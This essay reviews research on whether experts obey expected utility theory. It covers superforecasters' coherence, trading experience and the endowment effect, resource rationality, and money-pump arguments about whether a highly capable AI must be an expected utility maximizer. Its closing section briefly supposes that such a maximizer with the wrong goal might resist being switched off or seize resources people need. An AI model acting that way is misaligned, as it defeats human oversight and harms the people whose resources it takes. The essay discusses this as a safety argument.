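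Superforecasters who got a problem wrong generally missed by about as much as other people who got it wrong. On the cancer problem, their average error was 44 percentage points, compared with 52 for regular forecasters and 47 for undergraduates. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were more likely to know or apply Bayes' rule, but that those who didn't had no better intuition about the answer than other people. That may be slightly too strong, because the superforecasters' errors were smaller in eight of the ten comparisons. However, only one difference was statistically significant, and only about 15 superforecasters got the HIV problem wrong.

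The groups differed in more than forecasting skill. All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, and about two thirds of superforecasters had a postgraduate degree, while the undergraduates had no degree yet. The regular forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. The project's training module warned against base-rate neglect, so any superforecasters who had taken it knew about the main error to avoid in these problems. Forecasters received an electronic book and undergraduates received $10, regardless of how many answers they got right. Superforecasters tend to be unusually motivated, and some of their advantage may come from working the problems out on paper.

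Only 52% of the invited superforecasters and 47% of the invited regular forecasters answered the second survey. If people who enjoy such puzzles were more likely to reply, both groups' scores are too high. The response rates are similar enough that this bias probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

### Choosing what to find out

The first survey tested whether people look for the right evidence. Of those invited, 69% of superforecasters and 48% of regular forecasters answered it. In one task, participants intercepted a message ordering a missile strike and had to work out whether the Red or the Blue team had sent it. The message used a code called Alpha and a low radio frequency. Participants could look up two of four facts: how often Red used Alpha, how often Blue did, and how often each team used low frequencies.

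The useful choice is to look up the same feature for both teams. Red may use Alpha 80% of the time, but if Blue uses it 95% of the time, the message is slightly more likely to be Blue's. Only two of the six possible pairs of facts allow such a comparison, so choosing at random would succeed a third of the time. Superforecasters chose a useful pair 41% of the time, regular forecasters 36% and undergraduates 32%. The differences between groups could be due to chance, and superforecasters were only just significantly better than random choice.

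They did better on a medical problem. A patient has either disease A, with probability 80%, or disease B, with probability 20%. The doctor can order a test and will treat whichever disease is more likely given the result. One test is positive for 90% of patients with A and 20% of those with B. The other is positive for 90% of patients with B and 10% of those with A. Many people pick the first test because it is likely to come back positive for the disease they already suspect, a mistake called congruence bias.

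| | Chance of treating the right disease |
|---|---|
| No test | 80% |
| Test that looks for A | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88% |
| Test that looks for B | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 90% |

The second test is better, and 77% of superforecasters chose it, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of undergraduates. This choice problem comes closer to testing expected utility maximization than the Bayesian problems do, because participants must choose an action by its consequences. It is a mild challenge, though, since choosing the wrong test lowers the chance of correct treatment by only two percentage points.

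In another medical problem, the patient has an 80% chance of one disease, and a scan could distinguish between two less likely ones. Neither result would change the treatment, because the first disease would still be the most likely. The scan was ordered by 29% of superforecasters, 37% of regular forecasters and 62% of undergraduates. But it had no stated cost, and an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent to a free scan that can't affect treatment, so ordering it isn't strictly a mistake.

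### One skill or several?

Mellers and colleagues also asked participants what probabilities they attached to phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" in an imaginary intelligence report. They treated this as a test of two weaker standards, consistency and discrimination. Superforecasters gave narrower ranges for each phrase and distinguished more sharply between the extreme phrases. But the event a phrase described affected their interpretations about as much as other people's. Probability theory doesn't specify how wide the range for "likely" should be, so these answers provide little evidence about coherence.

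Because superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task, Mellers and colleagues suggest that good judgment may be more of a single skill than psychologists had thought. Their correlations support this only modestly. The correlations between coherence, consistency and discrimination ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 means that one measure accounts for 4% of the variation in another.

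The argument for one skill relies more on a combined score, which had a correlation with being a superforecaster of 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. After a correction for measurement error, these correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.84. The correction divides each correlation by the square root of the score's reliability, which must have been about 0.4 in the first survey and 0.5 in the second. The researchers estimated reliability from how well the parts of the score agreed with one another, so less agreement leads to a larger correction. This assumes that the parts measure the same skill and disagree only because of noise, but the corrected correlations are supposed to be evidence that there is one skill.

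The combined score also separates superforecasters from the other participants, two thirds of whom were undergraduates in the second survey. Age, education, practice and motivation could all raise scores on several tests without a single underlying skill. Intelligence probably contributes, but its correlation with forecasting accuracy in the tournaments was only 0.23. A better test would compare coherence with accuracy among people of similar background. Ho and Budescu (2020) came closer to this by giving a coherence test to users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They found a correlation with accuracy that was high compared with earlier estimates.

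Accurate forecasters are often incoherent, which matters more for the question of expected utility. Most superforecasters gave an incoherent answer to the cancer problem, even though they belonged to the most accurate 2% of a very large group. Forecasting an election or a coup seldom requires the exact calculation that this problem does, and a rough adjustment in the right direction is often enough.

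### Three months or a year

A consistency check more relevant to real forecasts is whether probabilities rise enough as the time period gets longer. A government that falls within three months has also fallen within a year, so the probability for the year can't be lower than for the three months and should normally be much higher. If a government still in power at the start of each three-month period has a 15% chance of falling during it, the chance of a fall is 28% over six months and 48% over a year. Psychologists use the term "scope sensitivity" for taking such differences into account.

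Many people ignore the deadline when they estimate the chance of an event, because they answer an easier question that doesn't involve it, such as how shaky a government looks. The Good Judgment Project tested its forecasters for this by asking some of them for the chance that Assad's regime would fall within three months and others for the chance within six.

| | Within three months | Within six months | Implied chance in the second three months, if the regime survives the first |
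|---|---|---|---|
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 2% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 11% |

The regular forecasters' averages, 40% for three months and 41% for six, don't violate the rules of probability. But they imply that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would be almost certain to survive the next three if it got that far, which hardly anyone could have believed. The superforecasters' figures imply a slowly falling risk, which is much more plausible. No one answered both versions, so superforecasters couldn't have adjusted one answer to fit the other. Their lower figures were also closer to the truth, since Assad stayed in power for years afterward.

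This was an unusually extreme case. On other questions, regular forecasters were somewhat sensitive to scope, though less than they should have been. The superforecasters' advantage may come from how they work. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), poor forecasters tend to pick a number that matches a general feeling about the subject, while superforecasters break the question into pieces, which makes a deadline hard to overlook.

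Training may help as well. Forecasters learn not to judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, a mistake Tetlock compares with scope insensitivity. For example, a flood that kills 1,000 people somewhere in North America can't be less likely than such a flood caused by an earthquake that breaks a dam. The second sounds more convincing because it explains how the flood would happen. Tetlock warns that imagining many vivid scenarios can also make people's probabilities for all the possibilities add up to more than 100%, as happened with the officials in Friedman's survey.

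### Giving more weight to coherent forecasters

Coherence can also improve the forecasts of a group. Suppose one forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 50% chance of losing. A second forecaster says 30% and 70%. An analyst can first move each pair of answers to the nearest pair that adds up to 100%. This changes the first forecaster's answers to 60% and 40% and leaves the second's unchanged.

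The first step is bound to help. The first forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.32 if the candidate wins, and from 0.74 to 0.72 if the candidate loses. The original answers therefore score worse than the adjusted ones either way, which is a little like the sure loss in a money pump.

The analyst can then give more weight to forecasters who needed less adjustment. A simple average of the adjusted forecasts gives the candidate a 45% chance. If the second forecaster counts three times as much as the first, the average is 37.5%. This weighting may not improve accuracy, because the second forecaster may be perfectly consistent and wrong. It helps only if people with consistent answers also tend to know more or think more carefully.

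More coherent forecasters apparently do tend to be more accurate. Mellers and colleagues cite four studies in which giving more weight to coherent forecasters improved the accuracy of group forecasts, in some cases by more than 30% over a simple average. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes the largest test, which used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. Weighting the estimates by their likely credibility improved accuracy significantly, even compared with a method that already made them coherent. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018) reports a similar benefit from weighting intelligence analysts' judgments.

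A simple average is an easy benchmark to beat, and the Good Judgment Project beat it by giving more weight to people with good track records and to recent forecasts. Coherence weighting needs no track record, so an organizer can apply it on the first day of a tournament, or to questions that won't have an answer for decades. But these results don't show that learning to be more coherent would make a person more accurate, beyond the small gain from removing contradictions.

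### Rare and distant events

Tournament scores are least informative about very small probabilities. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance and a forecaster says 1%, the error raises the expected Brier score by 2 × 0.009² = 0.00016. Saying 60% when the chance is 70% raises it by more than 100 times as much. But the smaller error can matter more to a decision. Someone who cares only about expected value should pay up to $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 million. If they relied on the 1% forecast, they would pay up to $100,000.

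Superforecasters make fine distinctions that carry information. When Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues rounded superforecasters' predictions to the nearest 10%, accuracy fell significantly. Steps of 10 percentage points are still far coarser than the difference between 1% and 0.1%.

The wording of a question may also matter most when probabilities are small. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, people gave very different estimates of the risk of human extinction depending on whether they answered in percentages or in odds such as 1 in 1,000. A consistent person would give the same estimate both ways. An employee of the institute wrote in the comments under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised its staff. The employee expected superforecasters to be less affected because they are more fluent with probabilities, which is plausible,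 but the survey didn't include them.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, some as far ahead as 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters didn't beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Superforecasters also badly underestimated progress in AI. On average, they gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks, while the experts gave 24.6%.

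People who were more accurate on these short-range questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risks by 2100, so a good record is little help in deciding whose long-range estimates to trust. Consistency checks are among the few tests available before the outcomes are known. For instance, a forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 must be at least as high as their estimate for 2050, and their estimate of the total risk must be at least as high as their estimate for any single cause. If the estimates fail such a check, at least one of them is wrong, though estimates that pass can still be inaccurate.

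### Trade-offs and taboos

Tetlock's impressions of superforecasters offer some indirect evidence about their preferences. He describes them as unusually willing to state trade-offs that other people find offensive. For example, many law professors defend the legal system's refusal to say what probability of guilt counts as "beyond a reasonable doubt", because giving a number would mean admitting how many innocent people the courts are prepared to convict. Superforecasters tend to dislike that argument. Tetlock thinks many of them would also consider the idea of a sacred value silly, since nobody can attach infinite importance to anything when resources are scarce.

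This attitude fits expected utility theory, whose continuity axiom rules out infinitely important goals. But the evidence for it is Tetlock's observations of a group he knows and admires, which he didn't present as measurements. A superforecaster who is willing to make such trade-offs might also make them inconsistently, accepting one civilian death to prevent ten in one problem but refusing the same exchange when the question describes it differently. Reyna's intelligence agents were inconsistent in this way on the disease problem.

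## When do experts come closer, and what does falling short cost them?

Experience had opposite effects on different professionals. The Chicago traders were more consistent than students on the Allais problem but also more prone to myopic loss aversion. The wording of a problem affected intelligence agents' choices more than students'. Psychologists and economists have proposed several conditions under which experience should help: a regular environment, prompt feedback, time spent in a market, competition and high stakes. Each explains some of these results, but none reliably produces expected utility maximization.

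### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career showing where intuition fails, while Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition seemed to work. They expected to disagree about experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they found that they mostly agreed. Both would trust an expert's intuition if the situation offered reliable cues and the expert had had enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building usually shows signs that it is about to collapse. There are probably no such public signs that a stock is about to rise, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. In either case, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

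Poker meets both conditions despite the luck involved, because the odds are stable and players see thousands of hands. Weather forecasting meets them too. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, cite a study in which it rained 90% of the time when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain. These forecasters find out within a day whether it rained. By contrast, Tetlock's earlier study of long-range political forecasts found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The superforecasters' success came mostly on questions with much closer deadlines.

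Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Suppose a shop stocks 100 coats a month, and demand alternates between 80 and 140. The manager sells 80 coats one month and 100 the next, so average sales are 90 although average demand is 110. Larrick and Feiler report that people in this position underestimate demand even when they are trained in the basic principles and paid for accuracy.

The conditions apply to tasks, so one person can be an expert at some parts of a job and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical. For example, auditors may judge unpaid bills well and signs of fraud badly.

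These conditions help explain who judges accurately, but they explain less well who chooses consistently. The Omaha players who could insure their pots had an ideal environment by this standard, because the screen showed the exact odds and the result followed within seconds. Yet the more experienced players were more influenced by whether they were the favorite.

The likely reason is that the results contained almost no information about this mistake. Insuring an even chance of winning $100 costs 50 cents on average, while the result of gambling falls $50 above or below its average. A player comparing the two by results alone would need about 40,000 such gambles before the average cost reached twice its standard error. At one choice every 40 hands, that would take 1.6 million hands. The player could instead calculate the cost in a few seconds.

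### Trading sports cards

Market experience might make people's choices more consistent where other kinds of experience don't. The best-known evidence concerns the endowment effect, a reluctance to give up something one already has. In the standard test, an experimenter gives each person one of two items at random, such as a mug or a chocolate bar, and offers to swap it for the other. About half should accept, because about half will have received the item they like less. In the original experiment, only about a tenth did. If people prefer whichever item they own, fixed utilities for the two items can't explain their choices.

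List ran this test with sports memorabilia at a trading show. *Does market experience eliminate market anomalies?* (List, 2003) concludes that market experience plays a significant role in eliminating the effect. People who made six or more trades a month showed no significant reluctance to exchange. But they may have become frequent traders because they were already willing to trade, and List could correct for this only by making statistical assumptions.

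In a follow-up, List (2011) therefore assigned trading experience at random. He recruited 60 people who did not normally trade and gave half of them about $25 worth of cards, plus a lottery ticket for every trade they made. He then offered everyone an exchange three times over six months, with different items each time.

| Share who accepted the exchange | September | December | February |
|---|---|---|---|
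| Encouraged to trade | 10% | 34% | 55% |
| Not encouraged | 13% | 11% | 21% |

Chance does not easily explain the difference in February, though each group had only 29 people by then. List acknowledges another explanation. The first group had spent six months earning rewards for trading, and may have thought the experimenter wanted them to trade again.

Even if the effect is real, people learn this slowly in markets. Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, suggest that this is because reluctant people avoid the trades that would show them trading is safe. They had 74 students in Martinique trade everyday goods, such as coffee and rice, for three rounds. Some could choose whether to trade, while others lost their item if they didn't exchange it. In a later test with different goods, the students who had been free to trade still showed a clear endowment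 effect, but those who had been forced to trade did not.

The two items in these tests usually have similar market values, so refusing to exchange them costs little. The results don't show how experience would affect someone reluctant to sell a house or close a large position. Market experience also doesn't remove every kind of reference dependence. The Chicago traders, for example, showed myopic loss aversion.

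### Competition and stakes

Competition can make a group more rational even if no one in it learns, because people who make expensive mistakes lose their money and leave. Mistakes that cost little, such as buying the Omaha insurance, are much less likely to drive people out.

Competition also makes skill harder to see. Larrick and Feiler give the example of American football teams choosing college players. The teams' scouts are far better than novices at judging talent, but because every team has good scouts, no team reliably chooses better than the others. Similarly, financial analysts can estimate what a company is worth, but their rivals can too, so the remaining price movements are nearly unpredictable. When results depend mostly on luck, experts can learn little from them about their remaining mistakes.

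Higher stakes give people more reason to think, but not the knowledge to solve a problem correctly. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly produce errors, including base-rate neglect. Very large payments increased the time students spent by about 40% but improved their answers little or not at all. Large pots reduced the Omaha players' inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. These results suggest that higher stakes reduce carelessness more than they reduce errors people don't recognize.

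### Why skill transfers poorly

Larrick and Feiler find little evidence that expertise carries over from one field to another. If poker professionals had learned a general method for making decisions, they should also invest and plan well, but much of expertise consists of recognizing patterns particular to one field. Chess masters can remember a position from a real game after a brief look, but they are no better than other people at remembering pieces placed at random. Likewise, noticing that an opponent bets too much with mediocre hands doesn't help a poker player value a bond.

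The same rules of good decision making apply in situations that look very different. A general who keeps attacking because of the soldiers already lost and an investor who keeps a bad stock because of its purchase price are both giving weight to losses they can't recover. Someone who learns to ignore such losses in one situation may not think to do so in the other. People also tend to credit their successes to judgment and blame their failures on circumstances, which makes it harder to notice a lesson in the first place.

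Explicit teaching does better. Larrick and Feiler describe experiments in which brief lessons on ignoring unrecoverable costs improved people's decisions in other settings, and even a month later. The habit of trading also transfers. In another study by List, people who traded sports cards very often showed a weaker endowment effect with mugs and chocolate bars. Trading cards couldn't have taught them the value of mugs, but the steps of an exchange are the same for any goods.

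Experts may be slow to recognize the limits of their skill. In one study, information technology specialists estimated facts about their field more accurately than students did, but they also gave narrower ranges. Both groups were overconfident, since the ranges that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so less than half the time.

### Do people want to obey the axioms?

Some of the remaining gap may be mistakes that people would correct if they saw them, as Savage did with his answers to Allais. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this in *When Choices Are Mistakes* with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. They explained six axioms using colored circles and asked participants whether they wanted some of their choices made according to each one. About 85% did. Only about 10% accepted rules designed to be the opposite of the axioms, so most weren't just agreeing to whatever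 they saw.

Participants then chose between gambles. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each contradiction and let them drop the axiom, change their choices or leave everything as it was. These are the results for three of the axioms and for the opposite of independence:

| Rule the participant had accepted | Violations | Left inconsistent | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
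|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |

(The remaining participants did both, or made changes that still broke the rule.)

Across all six axioms, participants were far more likely to change their choices than to give up the axiom. This is good evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but the evidence is much stronger for transitivity than for independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's paradox. Participants changed their choices to fit independence only slightly more often than to fit its opposite, and the difference could easily be due to chance because there were only 29 violations of the opposite rule.

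Leaving a contradiction in place doesn't show that someone rejects the axiom. Participants were even less likely to correct violations of dominance, although dominance was the most popular axiom and hardly anyone would defend choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect. They may have found it hard to see how rules about mixtures of chances applied to their choices, or been tired.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tried to separate mistakes from deliberate violations, all involving some "education" or "preaching". Participants who have just heard an axiom explained may defer to the explanation. Repeating the experiment with traders or poker professionals would show whether experts who have thought about risk for years are more willing to defend their choices.

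### The cost of thinking

Other departures may be sensible because thinking takes time and effort. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea under the name "resource rationality" in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They propose that people should use the method of deciding, h, that maximizes

E[utility of the result of using h] − E[cost of using h]

For example, suppose the best possible choice is worth $100. A simple rule gets 99% of that value and takes no time, while a full calculation finds the best choice but takes $2 worth of time. The person ends up with $99 using the rule and $98 using the calculation, so the rule is better, although an observer who ignored the time would record a 1% error. If the best choice is worth $1,000 and the calculation still takes $2 worth of time, the rule loses $10 and the calculation is better. The two are equally good when the best choice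 is worth $200.

A simple rule can also outperform an optimizing one even when the effort it saves isn't counted. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) point to findings that simple strategies sometimes match or beat optimizing strategies that need more information. For example, dividing money equally among assets matched or beat many portfolio optimization methods.

The effort of thinking is a weaker excuse for professionals than for other people. If the $100 decision comes up 500 times and one calculation settles every case, the calculation costs $2 in total and the rule costs $500. This is why poker professionals study common situations with solvers before they play. Saving effort also doesn't explain why players bought the Omaha insurance, since they could refuse it by doing nothing, and refusing had the highest expected value.

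Resource rationality, like redescribing outcomes, can explain too much. An analyst who may assume any cost of thinking can justify almost any choice, so a real test has to vary the cost. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018), a study of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they start from. As the theory predicts, participants moved further from the starting number when errors cost more, and less far when time cost more.

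The Nairobi students also faced an anchoring problem, and very large payments did little to improve their answers. The two results are compatible if people choose fairly sensibly how much effort to make but don't always know how to use it. The two explanations of the gap would then apply to different errors. Some errors would shrink if the decision mattered more, and others would need training or a decision aid.

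### Does coherence pay?

Experts may have little reason to spend much effort on becoming more coherent. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the literature for evidence that incoherence causes material harm and found very little. None of the 107 articles from their search on money pumps showed a real person losing money repeatedly through circular preferences. They also asked roughly 1,000 decision researchers for examples. Respondents mentioned ten studies, only one of which seemed worth a closer look.

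The most direct tests come from research on preference reversals. Suppose someone prefers ticket A, which has a high chance of a small prize, to ticket B, which has a low chance of a large one, but prices A at $3 and B at $5. If they will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell them B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3. The person has then lost $2 and has no ticket.

Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, four tested what happens when someone exploits them. In one, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds. In another, one group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, people kept reversing their preferences about as often but lost 39% less each time. These experiments show that incoherence costs money when someone exploits it, and that people learn quickly when the loss is obvious and repeated. Many real losses, such as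 those from the Omaha insurance, are neither obvious nor repeated.

Arkes and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Hardly any of the articles they reviewed measured costs, so their review mostly shows that researchers haven't looked for them.

Their argument that accuracy matters more than coherence is stronger. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. The South African government held a similar belief and delayed treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't would have approved the treatment, despite being incoherent.

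Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied 125 academics, almost all economists, and found no correlation between the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer. This supports this argument less than it might seem to, because they also report that men's beliefs about the test didn't explain whether they had taken it. If the men weren't acting on their beliefs, their decisions can't show how much harm inconsistent beliefs do. More coherent forecasters, however, do tend to be more accurate.

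Coherence matters more to people who already have good information. If a doctor knows how common a disease is and how often the test is wrong, only one interpretation of a positive result is coherent, and it is also the accurate one. But a doctor who has those facts wrong may gain nothing from combining them correctly.

Professionals do make such mistakes on problems from their own work. Kahneman and Klein recall a 1971 study in which statisticians and research methodologists, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition to choose sample sizes for realistic studies. They chose poorly and ignored rules they certainly knew. Mellers and colleagues cite other studies in which doctors and nurses neglected base rates and the wording of a problem affected physicians' answers. These findings make it hard to dismiss incoherence as a product of artificial puzzles, though most of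 the studies measured errors and not the resulting harm.

One study comes closer to measuring the harm from falling short. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, then built a statistical model of how each clinician used the scores. On new patients, almost every model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. A model had no information that its clinician lacked, but it always gave the same diagnosis for the same scores. The clinicians' inconsistency therefore made them less accurate, and presumably led to some patients being misdiagnosed.

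### Consistency and wealth

The best-known evidence linking consistent choices to better outcomes outside the laboratory comes from the Netherlands. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) asked more than 1,000 adults from a representative panel to divide a budget between two assets 25 times. Only one asset would pay out each time, and each was equally likely to do so. The participants' average consistency score was 0.88 on Afriat's index, the measure of how much money a person may be wasting through contradictory choices.

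People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, after adjusting for current income, education and family structure. Also adjusting for past income, attitude to risk and personality changed this difference little.

An effect of this size could come from small mistakes. A household that earns half a percentage point more on its savings each year will be about 16% richer after 30 years. But the study didn't observe such mistakes, and the correlation has other possible explanations. Wealthier people may have more practice at dividing money between investments. People who are careful by nature may both save more and concentrate more in experiments, and a personality test may not fully capture that carefulness. The index also doesn't test the independence axiom, so the study doesn't show that obeying that axiom, or maximizing expected utility in particular,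 makes anyone richer.

The participants were ordinary households, and the link may be weaker among experts. A trading firm can limit the damage from a trader's inconsistency by capping the size of positions, and a poker professional can avoid chasing losses by deciding in advance when to stop. Researchers could test whether consistency itself improves people's finances by randomly assigning training that makes them more consistent, as List did with market experience, and comparing their finances several years later.

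## Must a highly capable agent maximize expected utility?

Human experts often violate the axioms of expected utility theory and usually seem to lose little by it. But some AI researchers argue that inconsistent preferences waste resources, so a sufficiently capable AI system will behave like an expected utility maximizer whether or not its designers intended that. This would matter for safety, because a maximizer with the wrong goal might resist being switched off or take resources that people need.

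### The argument from wasted resources

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), presented at a conference in 2008, gave an early version of the argument. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by their own standards. Rivals may also exploit the inconsistency. Markets and natural selection therefore push agents toward rationality, but only where a rival is currently exploiting a mistake. An AI system that could examine and rewrite its own program could look for every weakness and remove it before anyone exploited it, provided this didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that such systems would come to behave like the rational agents of economic theory.

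In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2017) makes a more careful claim. An agent doesn't need an explicit utility function, and perfect consistency usually requires too much computation. But if an agent is much better than people at getting what it wants, any ways it still wastes things it wants will be too subtle for them to see, so it will look to them like an expected utility maximizer.

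This version still assumes that an agent that doesn't look like a maximizer must be wasting something. Yudkowsky says that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports this. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) examines the theorems that people usually cite and finds none that proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that an agent who obeys the axioms maximizes expected utility, but it doesn't cover what happens to an agent who violates them. The complete class theorem does concern wasteful strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. The argument therefore depends on money pumps, which require their own assumptions.

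### A money pump with prices

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the example of an academic who receives a job offer in 1955. The dean has three contracts:

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate cares more about rank when the salaries are close, so they prefer A to B and B to C. But the $1,000 difference between A and C outweighs rank, so they prefer C to A. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 each time to exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with A again and $60 less.

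A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by thinking ahead. They would pay to exchange B for A at the last step, so accepting B at the second step would leave them with A and less money. They prefer C to that, so they pay $20 for C and refuse any further trades. The pump fails because they have paid only for something they wanted.

But Gustafsson shows that a different series of offers works against people who think ahead. The dean announces all three in advance:

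1. Pay $20 now to keep A, and there will be no more offers.
2. If you refuse, you may exchange A for B.
3. If you refuse that too, you may exchange A for C.

The candidate reasons backward from the third offer, where they would take C because they prefer it to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. So refusing the first offer means ending up with B. If the candidate prefers A to B by more than $20, they pay, although they could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson extends the scheme with enough extra rounds that the candidate pays over $1 million, as long as small changes in money don't alter the preferences.

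The candidate could still escape by deciding at the start to refuse everything and then sticking to that plan. But this would mean turning down C at the last step, even though they prefer it to A. It is also unclear why they would choose this plan. Since they could end up with any of the three contracts, there is always another plan whose result they prefer.

### Independence and planning ahead

The argument for independence depends more heavily on how the agent plans. Yudkowsky uses a version of Allais's problem, in which a person prefers a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Someone will toss a coin, and the person gets nothing if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person gets $1 million if a switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A.

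Before the toss, A is a 50% chance of $1 million and B is a 45% chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A becomes a certain $1 million and B becomes a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A. Compared with leaving the switch alone, they have lost one penny if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails.

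This person considered only one step at a time. Someone who thinks ahead would realize that they would move the switch back after tails, so they wouldn't pay the first penny. But that would leave them with A, and before the toss they prefer B. If an exploiter offered to lock the switch at B for $100, they would accept if they still preferred B to A at that price. They could have had the same gamble for a penny by moving the switch and leaving it there, so they would have wasted $99.99.

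A third kind of person chooses a complete plan before the toss and keeps to it. They pay a penny to move the switch to B and leave it there even if the coin lands tails. They waste no money, but their preferences between gambles still violate independence.

| How the person plans | What they do | Waste |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Move the switch to B, and back after tails | 1 or 2 cents |
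| Predicting their later choices | Pay $100 to lock the switch at B | $99.99 |
| Choosing a plan and keeping to it | Move the switch to B and leave it there | None |

The argument rules out the third kind of person only if we accept what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Once the coin has landed tails, for example, what the person would have got for heads shouldn't affect their choice. The principle is reasonable, and Gustafsson argues that people who stick to plans run into other problems. But an AI system designed to keep to its plans wouldn't suffer a sure loss here, so avoiding such losses gives it no reason to adopt the principle.

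Even with this principle, there seems to be no true money pump for continuity. For example, a person might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and still pay a penny when the chance is one in a trillion. This may be strange, but the person gets what they paid for each time. Gustafsson concedes that the best available argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument".

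### Any behavior fits some utility function

Another objection is that the argument's conclusion is empty. An agent who pays a penny each time to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple seems to have circular preferences. But the agent might value a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two. As with human experts, a utility function can fit anything an agent does if it can depend on every detail of the situation. Saying that capable agents will maximize some utility function therefore doesn't rule out any behavior.

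Defenders can reply that the argument applies to agents that want more of something definite, such as money, time or saved lives. Yudkowsky's examples all assume such an agent. The assumption is often reasonable, because companies build AI systems to get particular results, and a system that kept paying for pointless trades would earn less. But then most of the prediction comes from knowing what the system wants. Someone who knows that an AI system is trying to make money can predict a good deal about it without knowing whether it obeys independence.

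### Refusing certain trades

Critics have had the most success attacking the completeness axiom. Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If the two were exactly equal in value, the extra dollar would settle the choice. Such a person has a "preferential gap" between the two, which completeness forbids.

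Such a gap can lead to a loss. Suppose the person has the egg and $100. They have no preference between that and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. They trade the egg and the $100 for the album, then the album for the egg. They have lost $100, although neither trade went against their preferences.

Thornley's solution is a rule that an agent must never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. The person turned down the egg with $100 when they took the album, so they must now refuse the egg alone. Refusing it doesn't go against their preferences, because they have none between the album and the egg. By contrast, the job candidate who refuses every offer has to turn down a contract they prefer. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what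 trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Thornley argues that if the agent doesn't know what trades are coming, a loss may be due to poor information rather than a fault in its preferences.

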